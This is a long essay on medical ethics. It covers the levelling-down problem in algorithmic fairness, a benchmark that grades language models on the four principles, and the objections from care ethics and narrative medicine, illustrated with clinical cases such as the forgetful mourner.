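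Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down predictably results from how developers enforce fairness between groups. A score can satisfy equal opportunity at any detection rate, including zero, so one that never raised an alarm would pass. Developers usually choose the most accurate model whose results are equal enough across groups. Changing the predictions the model is least sure about makes the groups equal with the least loss of accuracy, and this means finding more cases in the worse-served group and fewer in the better-served one.

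Accuracy can be misleading here. Raising the sepsis score's threshold in A leads to ten more missed cases but 45 fewer false alarms, so total errors fall from 100 to 65. The score looks more accurate, although its net benefit has fallen from 80 to 75. Fairness reports can also hide this loss because, as Mittelstadt and colleagues found, they tend to give only the difference between groups. That difference would be zero whether the hospital had raised B to 90% or lowered A to 70%.

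To test their argument, the researchers ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both toolkits made the groups more equal partly by lowering the rate for the better-off group. The researchers also cite work by Zietlow and colleagues on image recognition, in which most methods improved equal opportunity by reducing the average detection rate in every group. The toolkit examples support the explanation of why levelling down happens, but they used income and credit data, not patient data, so they do not show how often it has happened in hospitals.

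#### Is levelling down ever justified?

Levelling down makes some patients worse off and nobody better off, which is hard to defend if one cares about how well off people are as well as about equality, as most egalitarians do. It is an improvement for a strict egalitarian, who values equality for its own sake and nothing else, but few philosophers hold this view. The patient in A whose sepsis goes undetected may also suffer a non-comparative injustice, a wrong done to her whatever happens to anyone else. Beauchamp and Childress's conditions on balancing would also count against the change, because the hospital could have done better by stopping after it lowered the threshold for B.

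Levelling down can also insult the people it is supposed to help. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Black and white residents were then equally without public pools, but Black residents could see that the city would rather close the pools than let them swim with white residents.

Kuppler and colleagues, whom Mittelstadt and colleagues criticize, see no obvious reason why some people should deserve a higher chance of error than others. That is a good argument for improving the score in B, but it doesn't justify missing more cases in A once the hospital has done all it can for B.

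Levelling down can also be a form of protest. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing all marriage licences until the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly make a model worse for the better-served group, so that a company has to improve it for everyone before selling it. In a hospital, though, this protest would harm patients whose sepsis went undetected.

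A stronger defence is that some apparent levelling down is redistribution. Mittelstadt and colleagues treat detection as something one group can gain without another losing it. This is plausible for software, but a response team can answer only a limited number of alerts. At the standard threshold, the score raises 180 alerts in A and 160 in B, 340 in total. Lowering the threshold in B alone would bring the total to 395. If the team can handle only 340, the hospital has to cut 55 alerts, which it can do by raising the threshold in A. Across both groups, the team still finds 160 cases and answers 180 false alarms, but it finds ten more of those cases in B and ten fewer in A.

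Whether the hospital has levelled down therefore depends on how many alerts its team can answer. If the team can answer 395, raising the threshold in A harms patients without helping anyone, but if it can answer only 340, raising the threshold makes the improvement in B possible. The equal opportunity criterion cannot distinguish the two cases because the detection rates are the same in both.

#### A minimum instead of equality

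Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rate constraints, which require a model to reach a set rate in every group. If the hospital set a minimum detection rate of 80%, it could lower the threshold in B and leave A at 90%. Making the score worse for A would not help the hospital meet the minimum, so it would do this only if it needed the staff time for B. In one test on the income data, the researchers raised women's rate of favourable decisions to match men's without lowering men's, but this reduced the model's accuracy more than the usual method did.

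The proposal resembles the decent minimum of health care that Beauchamp and Childress defend, and it has a similar weakness. A score that detected 80% of cases in B and 99% in A would meet the minimum, but patients in B might reasonably object to always getting only the minimum. Someone also has to set the minimum, and Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that mathematics alone cannot do this.

### Heinrichs's amendment to the principle of justice

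So far we have used the principles to test the score. Heinrichs argues that research on algorithms also reveals a flaw in the principle of justice, at least as people in health care now commonly interpret it.

On that interpretation, a fair decision is one that comes from a fair procedure. Heinrichs takes as the main example the work of Norman Daniels and James Sabin, who call their approach accountability for reasonableness. Because reasonable people disagree about how to ration care, Daniels and Sabin set conditions on how institutions decide:

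- The decision and the reasons for it must be public.
- The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant.
- People must be able to challenge the decision and have it revised.
- Some form of regulation must ensure that institutions meet the other conditions.

Heinrichs objects to the condition on relevance because a committee can leave race out of its reasons and still produce a policy that disadvantages one race, as research on algorithms has repeatedly shown. The problem is older than AI. American kidney transplant policy once gave weight to how well the donor's tissue matched the patient's, in order to gain as many years of healthy life as possible from each organ. Most donors were white, so patients of colour received fewer transplants. Fair-minded people could easily have accepted every reason behind the policy, and none of those reasons had to involve race.

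Heinrichs concludes that a just procedure must include measuring how a rule affects different groups. Algorithms can help with this as tools for measuring rather than intervening. The American system NarxCare, for example, estimates the risk that a patient will misuse prescription drugs, based partly on how many prescribers she has, how far she travels and how she pays. A patient who lives far from specialists or has no insurance can therefore look suspicious, and a doctor may refuse her pain relief. Heinrichs suggests that the same system could instead help identify people who have trouble getting care.

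Researchers were able to find racial bias in the cost-based score because the score had turned past inequality into numbers. Heinrichs also thinks the inequality would probably have gone unnoticed without the algorithm. That seems too strong, since researchers can compare spending and illness between groups without one. Heinrichs acknowledges that measurements can themselves be biased and cannot determine which differences are unjust.

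The argument supports the view that a procedural idea of justice is influential in medical ethics, though Heinrichs attributes that idea to Daniels and Sabin. Beauchamp and Childress discussed the kidney policy in early editions of their book and were concerned about its effect on access to transplants. But the argument also counts against Ahmad's suggestion that equal opportunity aligns with procedural impartiality, because comparing detection rates between groups is the kind of measurement Heinrichs wants to add when impartial procedures are not enough.

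### Grading language models on the four principles

*PRINCIPLISMQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also uses the principles to test what language models know about ethics. Each of its 3,648 questions is labelled with the principles it involves. Of these, 2,182 are multiple-choice and based on medical ethics textbooks. The other 1,466 are open-ended, such as whether to discharge or restrain a patient when either could be defended, and are based on cases from the *AMA Journal of Ethics*.

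For each open-ended case, the researchers used language models to list points from the journal's expert commentary, and medical experts checked the lists. A model gets full credit for each point it covers and half credit for a partial answer. Another language model marks the answers. Its marks agreed with the average of three clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.71 against 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement).

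OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 77.5 out of 100, followed by GPT-4.1 with 72.7. The best specialized medical model scored 65.9. These models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the pattern. Most models did better on the multiple-choice questions than on the cases, which Hong and colleagues interpret as a gap between knowing ethics and applying it. o3 was an exception, scoring 74.4 on the multiple-choice questions and 80.7 on the cases. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of question use different marking systems.

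In the cases used by Hong and colleagues, most models scored lowest on justice, though usually by only a few points. Beneficence was o3's lowest-scoring principle in the multiple-choice questions, at 66.6, but its highest in the cases, at 82.4. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that models struggle most with beneficence, especially in the cases.

Even a high score for justice would reveal little about whether a model is fair, because the score measures how many of the experts' points about justice the model mentions. Each model answered each question once, and the researchers did not change the patient's race or income to see whether the advice changed. The questions also provide no detection rates to compare between groups. A model could correctly explain why a hospital should detect sepsis equally well in two groups of patients and still miss more cases in one of them.

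## The objection from care ethics

A doctor can explain all four principles correctly and still fail to notice that her patient is frightened. Most people would fault the doctor. Care ethicists think the failure also points to a shortcoming in theories that define morality by impartial principles, because in those theories noticing is preparation for moral judgment and not part of it.

### Gilligan's two orientations

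Care ethics grew out of a dispute in psychology, which Sharpe (1992) recounts in *Justice and Care*. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg divided moral development into six stages. At the third, people are concerned mainly with relationships, trust and shared feelings. At the sixth, they reason from universal and impartial principles that they have chosen themselves. Kohlberg derived these stages from research on 72 boys. When he reported on both sexes in 1969, males tended to reach the fourth or fifth stage and females tended to stay at the third. He concluded that females were generally less mature in their moral reasoning.

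Carol Gilligan replied in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that the scale was at fault. Kohlberg had built it from boys' answers and assumed that morality was the same as justice. In her interviews with women, Gilligan found another way of approaching moral problems, which she called the care orientation. Someone using the justice orientation stands back from her relationships and judges conflicting claims by a standard of equal respect, while someone using the care orientation starts with the relationship and asks how to respond to the other person's need.

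Suppose a dying man asks the nurses not to tell his daughter how ill he is, and she asks them directly. A nurse reasoning from justice would ask who has a right to the information, while one reasoning from care might ask what the man is afraid of, and how he and his daughter will get through his last weeks if neither can mention his death. Both nurses might keep his secret, but the second would probably also try to help him tell her himself.

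In *Moral orientation and moral development*, Gilligan (1987) compares the justice and care orientations to a drawing that people can see as either a vase or two faces. People can learn to see both, although one often seems more compelling. She denies that the orientations divide strictly by sex. She reports that both men and women could switch when asked, but women were more likely to favour care.

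Later research found a smaller difference than many readers of Gilligan expected. Jaffee and Hyde, in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that women scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on care reasoning and men 0.19 higher on justice reasoning. If scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of women score above the average man on care reasoning, compared with 50% if there were no gap. Jaffee and Hyde conclude that the evidence does not strongly support the idea that women mainly use one orientation and men the other. *Gender Differences in Moral Sensitivity* (2011) found a similarly small gap across 19 studies, with women scoring 0.25 standard deviations higher.

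Care ethicists do not need the claim about gender, because a way of reasoning can be valuable whoever uses it. Much of the field later took the direction named in the title of Tronto's *Beyond Gender Difference to a Theory of Care* (1987). In *The 'Voice of Care'*, Carse (1991) also sets the psychology aside and asks what the care orientation implies for medical ethics. She identifies four features of the justice orientation that care ethicists challenge: its commitment to impartiality, its reliance on principles, its distrust of emotion and its picture of relationships as agreements between equals.

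### Impartiality and the concrete other

Carse challenges the idea that taking up the moral point of view means giving no special weight to one's own attachments or anyone else's. On this view, the fact that an action would help a person's child is not in itself a moral reason for her to do it. Carse quotes Gilligan's worry that detachment breeds "moral blindness or indifference".

Suppose an 80-year-old man comes to an emergency department with pneumonia and refuses to be admitted. The doctor checks that he understands the danger and lets him sign himself out, as she would with any competent adult. She doesn't find out that his wife has dementia and can't be left alone overnight. If the doctor had asked why he kept looking at the clock, she might have arranged for somebody to stay with his wife, and he might have agreed to stay in the hospital.

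In *The Generalized and the Concrete Other*, the political philosopher Seyla Benhabib explains what has gone wrong in cases like this by contrasting two ways of regarding another person. We regard someone as a generalized other when we see an independent, rational agent with the same rights as everyone else, and as a concrete other when we see a particular individual with his own history, attachments and needs. The doctor respected the man with pneumonia as a generalized other. She knew he had a life outside the hospital, but that life did not affect what she thought she owed him.

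Benhabib judges impartial theories by one of their own standards. These theories often require people to test a judgment by putting themselves in the other person's place. But if the doctor knows only that the man is a rational adult, she can't distinguish his place from her own. She can imagine what she would want if she had pneumonia, but that tells her little about what he wants. On Nancy Fraser's reading of the argument, universalist theories can meet their own standards only by replacing solitary reflection with dialogue, and the generalized other with the concrete other. Fraser says she is not fully persuaded by how Benhabib connects these steps.

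Benhabib accepts universal morality, though readers sometimes group her with people who reject it. She describes her later project as a defence of moral and political universalism that does justice to its critics. She calls this position "interactive universalism", a name that appears in the title of a paper on her work, *Interactive Universalism, the Concrete Other, and Discourse Ethics*.

*Women and the standpoint of concrete others* (2013) questions whether a separate standpoint of the concrete other, opposed to that of the generalized other, is coherent. The pneumonia case somewhat supports this doubt. The doctor should ask about the man's circumstances because he is a person like any other patient, and she would owe the next patient the same question. Her reason for asking can therefore come from the generalized standpoint, even though only the man can tell her what his circumstances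 are.

Principlism already requires some of this. In Gillon's example of the two women with breast cancer, a doctor cannot work out what would benefit either woman without asking her. A principlist could say that the doctor in the emergency department applied respect for autonomy badly, since she treated a refusal as the end of the conversation.

### Principles, emotions and unequal relationships

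Carse accepts that some principles are prima facie and that applying them takes close attention to the case, but she objects that the principles cannot supply that attention. She gives the example of a rule to be kind. Everyone can agree to it, but an act that is kind in one situation is meddlesome in another, and people cannot use a further rule to determine which situation they are in.

A nurse on a stroke ward sees a patient struggling with his shirt buttons and does them up for him. An exhausted patient may be grateful, but one who has spent all week trying to manage the buttons himself may feel humiliated. Beneficence applies in both cases, and a nurse who knew only the principle could not tell them apart. Carse adds that a skilled nurse may respond without deliberating, much as people look away from someone who has just been embarrassed.

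Carse still gives principles a place because they remind people of what may be at stake and restrain them when they pursue someone else's good too eagerly. She describes care reasoning as sometimes guided by principles but not always derived from them. Beauchamp similarly writes that using principles well depends on character and moral insight. The disagreement is over how to use the details of a case. According to Carse, people in standard bioethics consult the details only to apply a principle. She thinks the details also show whether acting on the principle was right.

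Carse's challenge is that emotions help people notice things and also affect what an action is like for the person who receives it. For example, when a consultant describes a patient's incontinence to six students at the foot of her bed, a student who remembers being humiliated may see at once that the patient is ashamed, while the others miss it. Another doctor tells the same patient that her cancer has returned. He gives her accurate facts and answers all her questions, but he looks at his screen throughout. For Carse, his manner matters morally in itself, however good his motives.

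Beauchamp and Childress warned in their third edition, which Carse quotes, that compassion "may cloud judgment" and that constant contact with suffering can overwhelm a doctor. Carse agrees that doctors must be able to detach themselves when the patient's good depends on it. A surgeon, for example, should not weep while operating. But this is a reason for doctors to train their emotions rather than do without them.

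The last challenge concerns equality, by which Carse means the habit of picturing moral relationships as dealings between people of roughly equal power, who owe each other mainly non-interference unless they agree to more. Carse is not referring to formal justice. Carse quotes the philosopher Annette Baier, who observes that theories in this tradition deal with unequal relationships by a kind of "promotion" of the weaker party, so that doctor and patient look like equals.

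In care ethics, leaving a sick person alone can be neglect even when nobody has violated his rights. Suppose a man with kidney failure stops coming for dialysis. He is an adult and has a right to refuse treatment, so the clinic sends a letter and closes his file. A clinic that took his dependence seriously would call him, and might learn that he had lost his lift to the hospital.

Sharpe applies this challenge to two contract-based theories of medical ethics. In H. Tristram Engelhardt's libertarian theory, a doctor's duty to help arises from the patient's consent. Infants, who cannot consent, have no moral claims of their own and get only secondary protection, justified by its usefulness. Robert Veatch's theory starts with a contract on the principles people would agree to behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position in society. A second contract, between society and the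 medical profession, sets doctors' duties, and a third, between doctor and patient, fills in the rest.

Sharpe objects that a patient in pain or in an emergency is in no position to bargain. A contract also cannot anticipate everything that treatment will involve. If it requires the doctor to act "as needed", the patient has to trust the doctor's judgment, which the contract was supposed to make unnecessary. Sharpe prefers the view of Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma that a doctor who publicly offers her skills to people who are ill takes on a duty to act in their interests. On this view, she owes care to an unconscious stranger who arrives by ambulance, even though they have made no agreement.

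These criticisms are much weaker against principlism. Beauchamp and Childress treat beneficence as a principle in its own right, which obliges people even if they have not consented to it. Their fair-opportunity rule also starts from inequality. Carse replies in part that bioethicists usually understand beneficence as an abstract concern for people as fellow human beings, whereas care is directed at a particular person. But she also credits bioethicists, including Beauchamp and Childress, with moving towards an ethic of care when they came to judge informed consent less by what the doctor disclosed and more by what the patient understood.

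### Justifying a rule and deciding at the bedside

Defenders of impartiality have a reply to most of these examples. They distinguish between justifying a rule and deliberating about what to do, and say that impartiality governs only the justification. If people had to choose rules for a hospital without knowing whether they would be patients, nurses or taxpayers, they would probably want each nurse to give her own patients more attention than other nurses' patients. A nurse who follows this rule is partial to her own patients, but the rule is impartial because it favours nobody in particular and gives every nurse the same duty.

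Stark (2010), in *Abstraction and Justification in Moral Theory*, argues that several care ethicists have overlooked this distinction. For example, she says, a utilitarian can believe that the right act is whichever produces the most happiness and still advise people not to calculate happiness when they make decisions, perhaps because they calculate badly. Similarly, the veil of ignorance is for choosing principles of justice. Citizens who apply those principles need to know a great deal about their society, so it would be absurd for them to stay behind the veil. Stark directs this argument mainly at Alison Jaggar, who had contrasted the impersonal thinking of justice theorists with the personal thinking of carers, and she believes Benhabib made a similar mistake.

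Carse had considered the distinction in 1991, when its defenders included the philosopher Thomas Hill. She grants that impartial principles can help clarify what doctors in general owe their patients. She also accepts that an impartial argument could justify the requirement to attend to particular people. But she denies that the impartial standpoint has a special authority that makes it always decisive.

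An intensive care unit might limit visits to one hour a day. Everyone benefits from less noise and infection, so people who did not know which patient they would be might well choose the rule. But if a confused patient pulls out her lines whenever her daughter leaves, her nurse may conclude that the rule is wrong in this case. For Carse, that judgment counts as evidence against the rule. A defender of impartiality would say that the unit needs a better rule, with an exception for patients who come to harm without a relative present, and that the better rule also has an impartial justification.

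Both would let the daughter stay, and the remaining difference is even narrower for principlism. Beauchamp and Childress justify principles by reflective equilibrium, in which a firm judgment about a case can lead people to revise a principle. This gives the nurse's judgment much of the standing Carse wants it to have. But reflective equilibrium relies on the judgments people least suspect of bias, and a nurse's judgment might not qualify if she has become fond of the patient. A care ethicist would answer that her attachment helps her understand the patient better.

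Carse (1998) returned to the debate in *Impartial Principle and Moral Context*. She examined two attempts to accommodate care, one treating impartiality as a constraint on deliberation and the other treating it as a constraint on justification. She conceded that impartiality is more compatible with care than many of its advocates had recognized, but argued that both attempts fail in crucial ways.

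Stark's argument does not refute this position, because Carse does not claim that an abstract justification requires people to deliberate abstractly. Another of Stark's points applies more directly to Carse. Care ethicists who allow the cautious use of principles have given up most of their disagreement with universal theories on this subject, since no sensible universalist recommends using principles recklessly.

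The remaining case is that of a nurse who is confident of a judgment but cannot state it as a general exception. After three weeks with a patient who cannot speak, she is sure that the patient's cries mean fear and not pain, though she can't say how she knows. She may well be right, and a doctor would be foolish to ignore her just because she has no criterion. But people with prejudices also feel sure of things they cannot explain, so her colleagues have good reason both to act on her judgment and to check it by seeing whether the patient settles when somebody sits with her.

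### Caring as a virtue

Beauchamp and Childress respond to care ethics by making care a virtue. In the ninth edition, they discuss it in the chapter on moral character, in a section called "The Central Virtue of Care/Caring". The chapter on moral theories has sections on utilitarian, Kantian, rights and virtue theory, but none on care ethics. They therefore treat care as a trait that a good doctor or nurse should have, not as a rival account of what makes actions right.

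This arrangement answers the challenge about emotion fairly well. A caring doctor has certain feelings at the right times and shows them, so a theory that makes care a central virtue has no reason to treat emotion as a mere disturbance. The arrangement also helps with the stroke patients, because a caring nurse is more likely to see which of them wants help. Carse herself concluded that care ethicists would need an account of the virtues of a caring person. She found a precedent in Aristotle, who held that practical wisdom goes beyond any set of rules.

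It does less to answer the challenge about impartiality. A virtue affects how well someone perceives a case and acts in it, but in the book's method only a norm can outweigh another norm. When the nurse in intensive care wants to break the visiting rule, she has to appeal to non-maleficence by saying that the rule is causing harm, rather than simply cite her care for the patient. This is rarely difficult, because a caring person can usually name the need she has noticed. But a care ethicist who thinks the relationship itself gives the nurse a reason, whatever the principles say, will feel that Beauchamp and Childress have not addressed her claim.

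The arrangement also separates care from fairness. Staff can use the chapter on justice to decide who should get the last place in a programme without referring to the virtue of care, which then governs how they treat the person who gets it. Ahmad's paper describes care ethics as "situating fairness in empathy". If that is right, the separation would be a serious omission. Carse, however, does not locate fairness in empathy. She says that care ethicists question whether justice is sufficient, not whether it is important, and suggests that an adequate theory would combine justice and care.

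The philosopher Michael Slote comes much closer to Ahmad's description. In his summary for *A symposium on Michael Slote's The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2010), Slote argues that care ethics can be a complete moral theory, and that empathy can explain justice, respect and autonomy. Whether fairness can be based on empathy depends on how well it works for people whom nobody in the hospital knows or likes.

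### Favouritism, strangers and exploited carers

It is easier to empathize with some people than with others. Nel Noddings, one of the founders of care ethics, admits in the same symposium that people are already inclined to sympathize with family, friends and those "like us". With others, they may have to make a moral effort to pay attention, and may even resist it. A nurse who relied on her feelings might spend longer with patients who remind her of her parents. The white medical students and residents who held false beliefs about Black people's bodies also rated a Black patient's pain lower. It is hard to see how more empathy would have corrected them if they did not believe the pain was there.

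Koehn, in *Rethinking Feminist Ethics*, raises the related objection that ethics of care and empathy favour the caregiver's perspective and can fail to respect the person receiving care. Carse replies that respect should be part of the idea of caring. Sharpe says that a caring doctor respects autonomy because it is part of the patient's good, not as a matter of principle. This is a weak point in her account. If a competent woman refuses a ventilator and her doctor sincerely believes that the refusal is bad for her, the doctor may be tempted to override her autonomy if he values it only as one part of her good. A separate principle of respect for autonomy protects patients from people, including caring ones, who are certain that they know best.

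Care ethics also has difficulty with strangers. In Noddings's account, caring usually begins with attention. The carer listens, comes to feel something close to what the other person feels, and then sets aside her own purposes to help. Noddings says this process often breaks down when the other person is far away. A carer may feel for the victims of a distant famine, but she cannot respond to every appeal, and if she tries she may reach "empathic exhaustion". Noddings therefore recommends distinguishing what individuals are responsible for from what people must do collectively.

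Some of the people who need a hospital's care are strangers to its staff. In the earlier example of faulty records, 200 people in need had no diagnosis on file because they rarely saw a doctor. No nurse will notice that they are frightened, because no nurse has met them. Somebody has to count them first, and counting treats them as generalized others. Scarcity makes the problem worse. If two patients need the last intensive care bed, a doctor who attends closely to both may understand exactly what each stands to lose and still not know who should get the bed.

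Virginia Held, herself a leading care ethicist, warned early that people might decide that "the rich will care for the rich and the poor for the ..." and leave the gap between them as it was. Everyone in such a society could be attentive and kind while the public hospital still had only half the nurses it needed.

Other critics worry about the carers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* reports the charge that care ethics is a kind of "slave morality" that praises qualities subordinate people have had to develop. Nurses, most of them women, have often worked unpaid after their shifts because the alternative was to leave a patient alone. An ethic of only responding to need would give their employers no reason to hire more staff. Carse accepts this danger. She wants an account of care to include proper regard for oneself, and she wants medical students to examine how gender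 has shaped the division of work and authority between doctors and nurses.

### Joining care with justice

Held, Tronto and Eva Feder Kittay respond by extending care ethics beyond personal relationships. Held's *The Ethics of Care* (2006) applies it to political and global questions. Tronto starts by arguing, in a passage that Stark quotes, that moral and political judgments should take account of the lives and concerns of everyone, including people who lack "the eloquent language of the academy". She thinks this would change common ideas about what people deserve. Many Americans believe that people are entitled to what they have earned, but Tronto holds that "people are entitled to what they need because they need it".

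Stark points out that this is a universal principle. It is also a material principle of justice, based on need. Stark doubts that listening to everyone would lead people to adopt it. If belief in the work ethic is as common as Tronto says, many of the people she listens to will reject the principle. Stark suspects that Tronto would keep it anyway, which would mean that its support comes from something other than listening.

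The principle also doesn't settle which of the two patients should get the one bed, because both need it. Tronto's work is more useful earlier, when an institution decides what counts as a need and whom to ask. A hospital that defined need by consulting only its doctors might list diagnoses and leave out transport, childcare and fear of the bill.

Kittay addresses the exploitation of carers. Stark lists her among the care ethicists who argue for principles of care in a conventional way. In *Love's Labor* (1999), Kittay starts from the fact that everyone depends completely on other people at some point in life. Someone who looks after a dependent person has less time and energy to look after herself, so she comes to depend on support from others. Kittay compares this support to the work of a doula, who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. She concludes that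 society owes carers such support as a matter of justice.

On this account, the woman in the earlier example who is the sole carer of a disabled child has a claim to help that the woman with the identical chart lacks. Her claim depends on a relationship, as care ethicists would expect, but any carer in her position could make it, including one whom nobody at the hospital has met.

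## The objection from narrative medicine

A hospital that owes the carer help still has to find out that she looks after a child. Her chart does not mention him, so she has to tell somebody, and that person has to realize that it matters. Narrative medicine treats this kind of listening as part of a doctor's clinical skill. Narrative ethics makes the stronger claim that a patient's life story helps people understand moral decisions about her care and may even justify them.

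### Listening as a clinical skill

In *Narrative Medicine*, the physician Rita Charon (2001) proposes a model for practice in which doctors must be able to understand patients' stories and respond to them. She says they can learn this partly by reading literature closely and writing about their patients. The article opens with Ms Lambert, aged 33, who uses a wheelchair because of Charcot-Marie-Tooth disease, an inherited disorder that is also weakening her arms and hands. At a routine visit, her doctor asks about her seven-year-old son, Phillip. He had always been healthy, but his feet and legs have begun to weaken. Ms Lambert knows that he has the disease before any test confirms it, and she wonders how he will take it.

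A chart could record this as a change in the family history. Charon would call that logicoscientific knowledge, which any trained observer could collect and which holds across cases. Narrative knowledge concerns one person's situation as it unfolds over time. Here it includes the seven years Ms Lambert spent watching her son and daring to hope. Charon thinks doctors need both kinds, partly for practical reasons. A patient who does not feel heard may leave out part of her story, and the doctor may then order the wrong tests or miss the diagnosis. In 2001 Charon proposed, as a hypothesis for researchers to test, that narrative skill makes treatment more effective.

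Ahmad's paper describes narrative medicine as basing fairness partly on storytelling. Charon's article makes a weaker claim. It mentions justice as one of the subjects that doctors and the public have to discuss, and suggests that narrative skill would improve the discussion. On this view, listening helps people make fair decisions but does not define what is fair.

Narrative ethics does try to provide a standard. In *The Ethical Force of Stories*, a review of an article by Howard Brody and Mark Clark, Lagay (2014) finds the case for narrative medicine straightforward, since attending to patients' stories helps doctors. Things get "murkier", she writes, when people try to draw ethical conclusions from stories without appealing to rules or principles. A doctor could listen to Ms Lambert as Charon recommends and still decide what to do by weighing the four principles.

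### The forgetful mourner

*Principlism or narrative ethics* (McCarthy, 2003) compares the two approaches through a case from the 1995 *Hastings Center Report*. Mrs C, an 86-year-old Italian American woman with moderate dementia, lived with her son Tony until he fell ill and she moved to a nursing home. Two years later he died suddenly. Mrs C went to the funeral, but in the following weeks she kept asking how Tony was doing.

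Dr L, who directed the Alzheimer unit, decided that staff should answer truthfully and hoped that Mrs C would eventually remember. They told her at least fifteen times that Tony had died, and each time she grieved as if she had just heard the news. Then a nurse, Ms F, suggested that Mrs C put on the black dress she had worn to the funeral. This seemed to help. Mrs C still talked about Tony, but she stopped asking how he was.

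A principlist sees a conflict between non-maleficence and the rule that doctors should tell the truth, which Beauchamp and Childress derive from respect for autonomy. Their conditions on balancing count against repeatedly telling Mrs C the truth. After a dozen failed attempts, the staff had little reason to expect the next one to work, and the dress turned out to be a better alternative. McCarthy adds that the staff's reaction to Mrs C's pain could itself lead them to reconsider the rule, as reflective equilibrium allows.

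A narrativist starts with Mrs C's life and her son Tony's place in it. In one of the two published commentaries, Tony Yang-Lewis argues that dementia had damaged her memory but not necessarily her sense of who she was. Being Tony's mother was part of who she was, and telling her the truth respected that. In the other, Harry Moody condemns repeatedly telling her that Tony was dead: "No more poignant example of fanaticism is imaginable". He admires Ms F because she tried to communicate with Mrs C without deciding in advance what the result should be. The dress acknowledged Mrs C's loss whether or not she accepted that Tony was dead.

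So an appeal to Mrs C's life did not produce agreement about the fifteen tellings. Yang-Lewis could cite Mrs C's relationship with Tony to defend them, while someone else might say that a woman who loved her son so much should not have to lose him every day.

### A decision as part of a life

Narrative ethics has no agreed statement, so McCarthy sets out the version she finds most defensible. It has three tenets:

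1. Every moral situation is unique, and general principles cannot fully capture its meaning.
2. A decision is justified by how well it fits the patient's life story or stories.
3. The aim is to open up dialogue and explore disagreements, and not necessarily to unify people's moral beliefs.

Brody helps to explain the first tenet by arguing that certain events make sense only as parts of a continuing story, and that much of medical ethics considers decisions apart from the patient's life. Suppose a chart records that a patient declined chemotherapy. She might have nursed her husband through the same treatment and know what it involves, or she might have refused everything since her daughter stopped speaking to her. The chart would record the same decision in both cases, but a doctor would have good reason to respond differently.

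The second tenet gives priority to the patient's own account, which other people may test against her family's accounts, the documents and what she has done. McCarthy calls this "narrative reflective equilibrium". The patient's story plays the part that the four principles play for Beauchamp and Childress, since it has a prima facie claim that further evidence can override. McCarthy notes that in 2001 the American Medical Association's ethics council recommended something similar for people deciding for incompetent patients. It advised them to consider how the patient constructed her identity or life story and to choose treatment that continues it in a meaningful way. Several treatments may do so, which the council counted as an advantage because nobody has to predict a single correct choice.

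The third tenet explains why narrativists want to hear from relatives, nurses and social workers as well as the patient, even if their accounts never agree. Jones (1999) limits this openness in *Narrative in medical ethics*, holding that a patient's story has many possible interpretations but that the patient is its "ultimate author". Brody denies that empathy means stepping into another person's shoes, because nobody ever fully understands someone else's pain.

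#### Who wrote the case?

Tod Chambers argues that nobody reports a case neutrally, because the writer chooses which facts to include and how to present them. McCarthy's summary of the forgetful mourner gives Mrs C's age, ancestry and diagnosis, but not her religion or how she had coped with earlier deaths. It also ends soon after the dress works. If it had ended at the fifteenth telling, the case would read as a warning against being honest regardless of the consequences.

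Principlists rely on case reports too, so Chambers's argument affects them at least as much. An account of Larry McAfee's case that ends with the court ruling is about the right to refuse a ventilator, while one that continues until he changes his mind is partly about what was wrong with the places where he had been living. Readers who saw only the shorter version might balance the principles carefully and never ask about his housing.

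### Mistaken stories and conflicting ones

McCarthy accepts that people can be wrong about their own lives, so her version tests patients' stories instead of simply believing them. The test works well enough for a man who says he drinks only on social occasions while his wife and his liver tests suggest otherwise. It is less reliable when other people's stories are the problem. If a woman's relatives have always called her a hypochondriac, a doctor who checks her account of chest pain against theirs may send her home while she is having a heart attack. Hilde Lindemann Nelson, whose work McCarthy draws on, argues that the dominant stories in a community can limit the moral agency of people whose own stories do not fit them.

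Michel Foucault held that lives are more fragmented than unified and that people can tell several stories about any one life. If so, there may be no single story for a decision to fit.

Conflicts between stories are also hard to settle. Lagay mentions a motorcyclist in his twenties who refuses both a leg amputation and the burn treatment that would keep him alive. He might describe a life built around speed and independence, while his mother might describe a young man who has recovered from every setback. Brody and Clark reply that people can judge stories by comparing them with other stories, and they distrust any story that stops people from looking for alternatives. But this is a general standard that applies to every story, regardless of who tells it. It may also fail to settle the case, since the motorcyclist and his mother could listen to each other and still disagree.

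Narrativists can say that his account should prevail because he is the author of his own story. That answer is reasonable but very close to respect for autonomy.

A choice may fit a person's life story perfectly and still not be right. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre judges choices by their consistency with the unity of a person's life and with the values of her community. Suppose a woman who has always put her family first refuses an expensive treatment to save them money. Her refusal fits both her life and her community's idea of a good mother. A doctor might think this is why somebody should ask her what she wants for herself. If she then changes her mind, a narrativist can call it a turning point in her story. But if turning points count as fitting, almost any choice could fit, so the standard rules out very little.

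Like care ethics, the standard gives staff no way to choose between two patients who both need the last place in a programme. If staff chose the one whose story moved them more, they would favour people who tell stories well.

McCarthy concludes that principlism and narrative ethics depend on each other. Principles are especially useful between strangers, and for legislators and others who write rules for people with different beliefs. Narrative ethics is better suited to the relationship between a patient and the professional caring for her. A good principlist pays attention to what is unique about each situation, and a good narrativist considers other people's stories and the meanings they share. McCarthy thinks either theory could justify telling Mrs C the truth, and that Dr L lacked the moral imagination Ms F had.

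This is convincing as advice about the skills that health professionals need. But the case makes agreement look easier than it is, because the dress was a solution that both sides could accept. If it had failed, the staff would have had to choose between telling Mrs C a sixteenth time and letting her believe that Tony was alive, and they could not have used McCarthy's conclusion to decide.

### When patients write to a language model

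A language model could take the carer's child into account if she mentioned him in a message. Patients increasingly describe their symptoms to such models in their own words, which might seem to be what advocates of narrative medicine want, but the model then also takes in each patient's tone, spelling and grammar. Unlike the tests described under individual fairness, which changed who the patient was, the experiments here mostly change how the patient's case is told.

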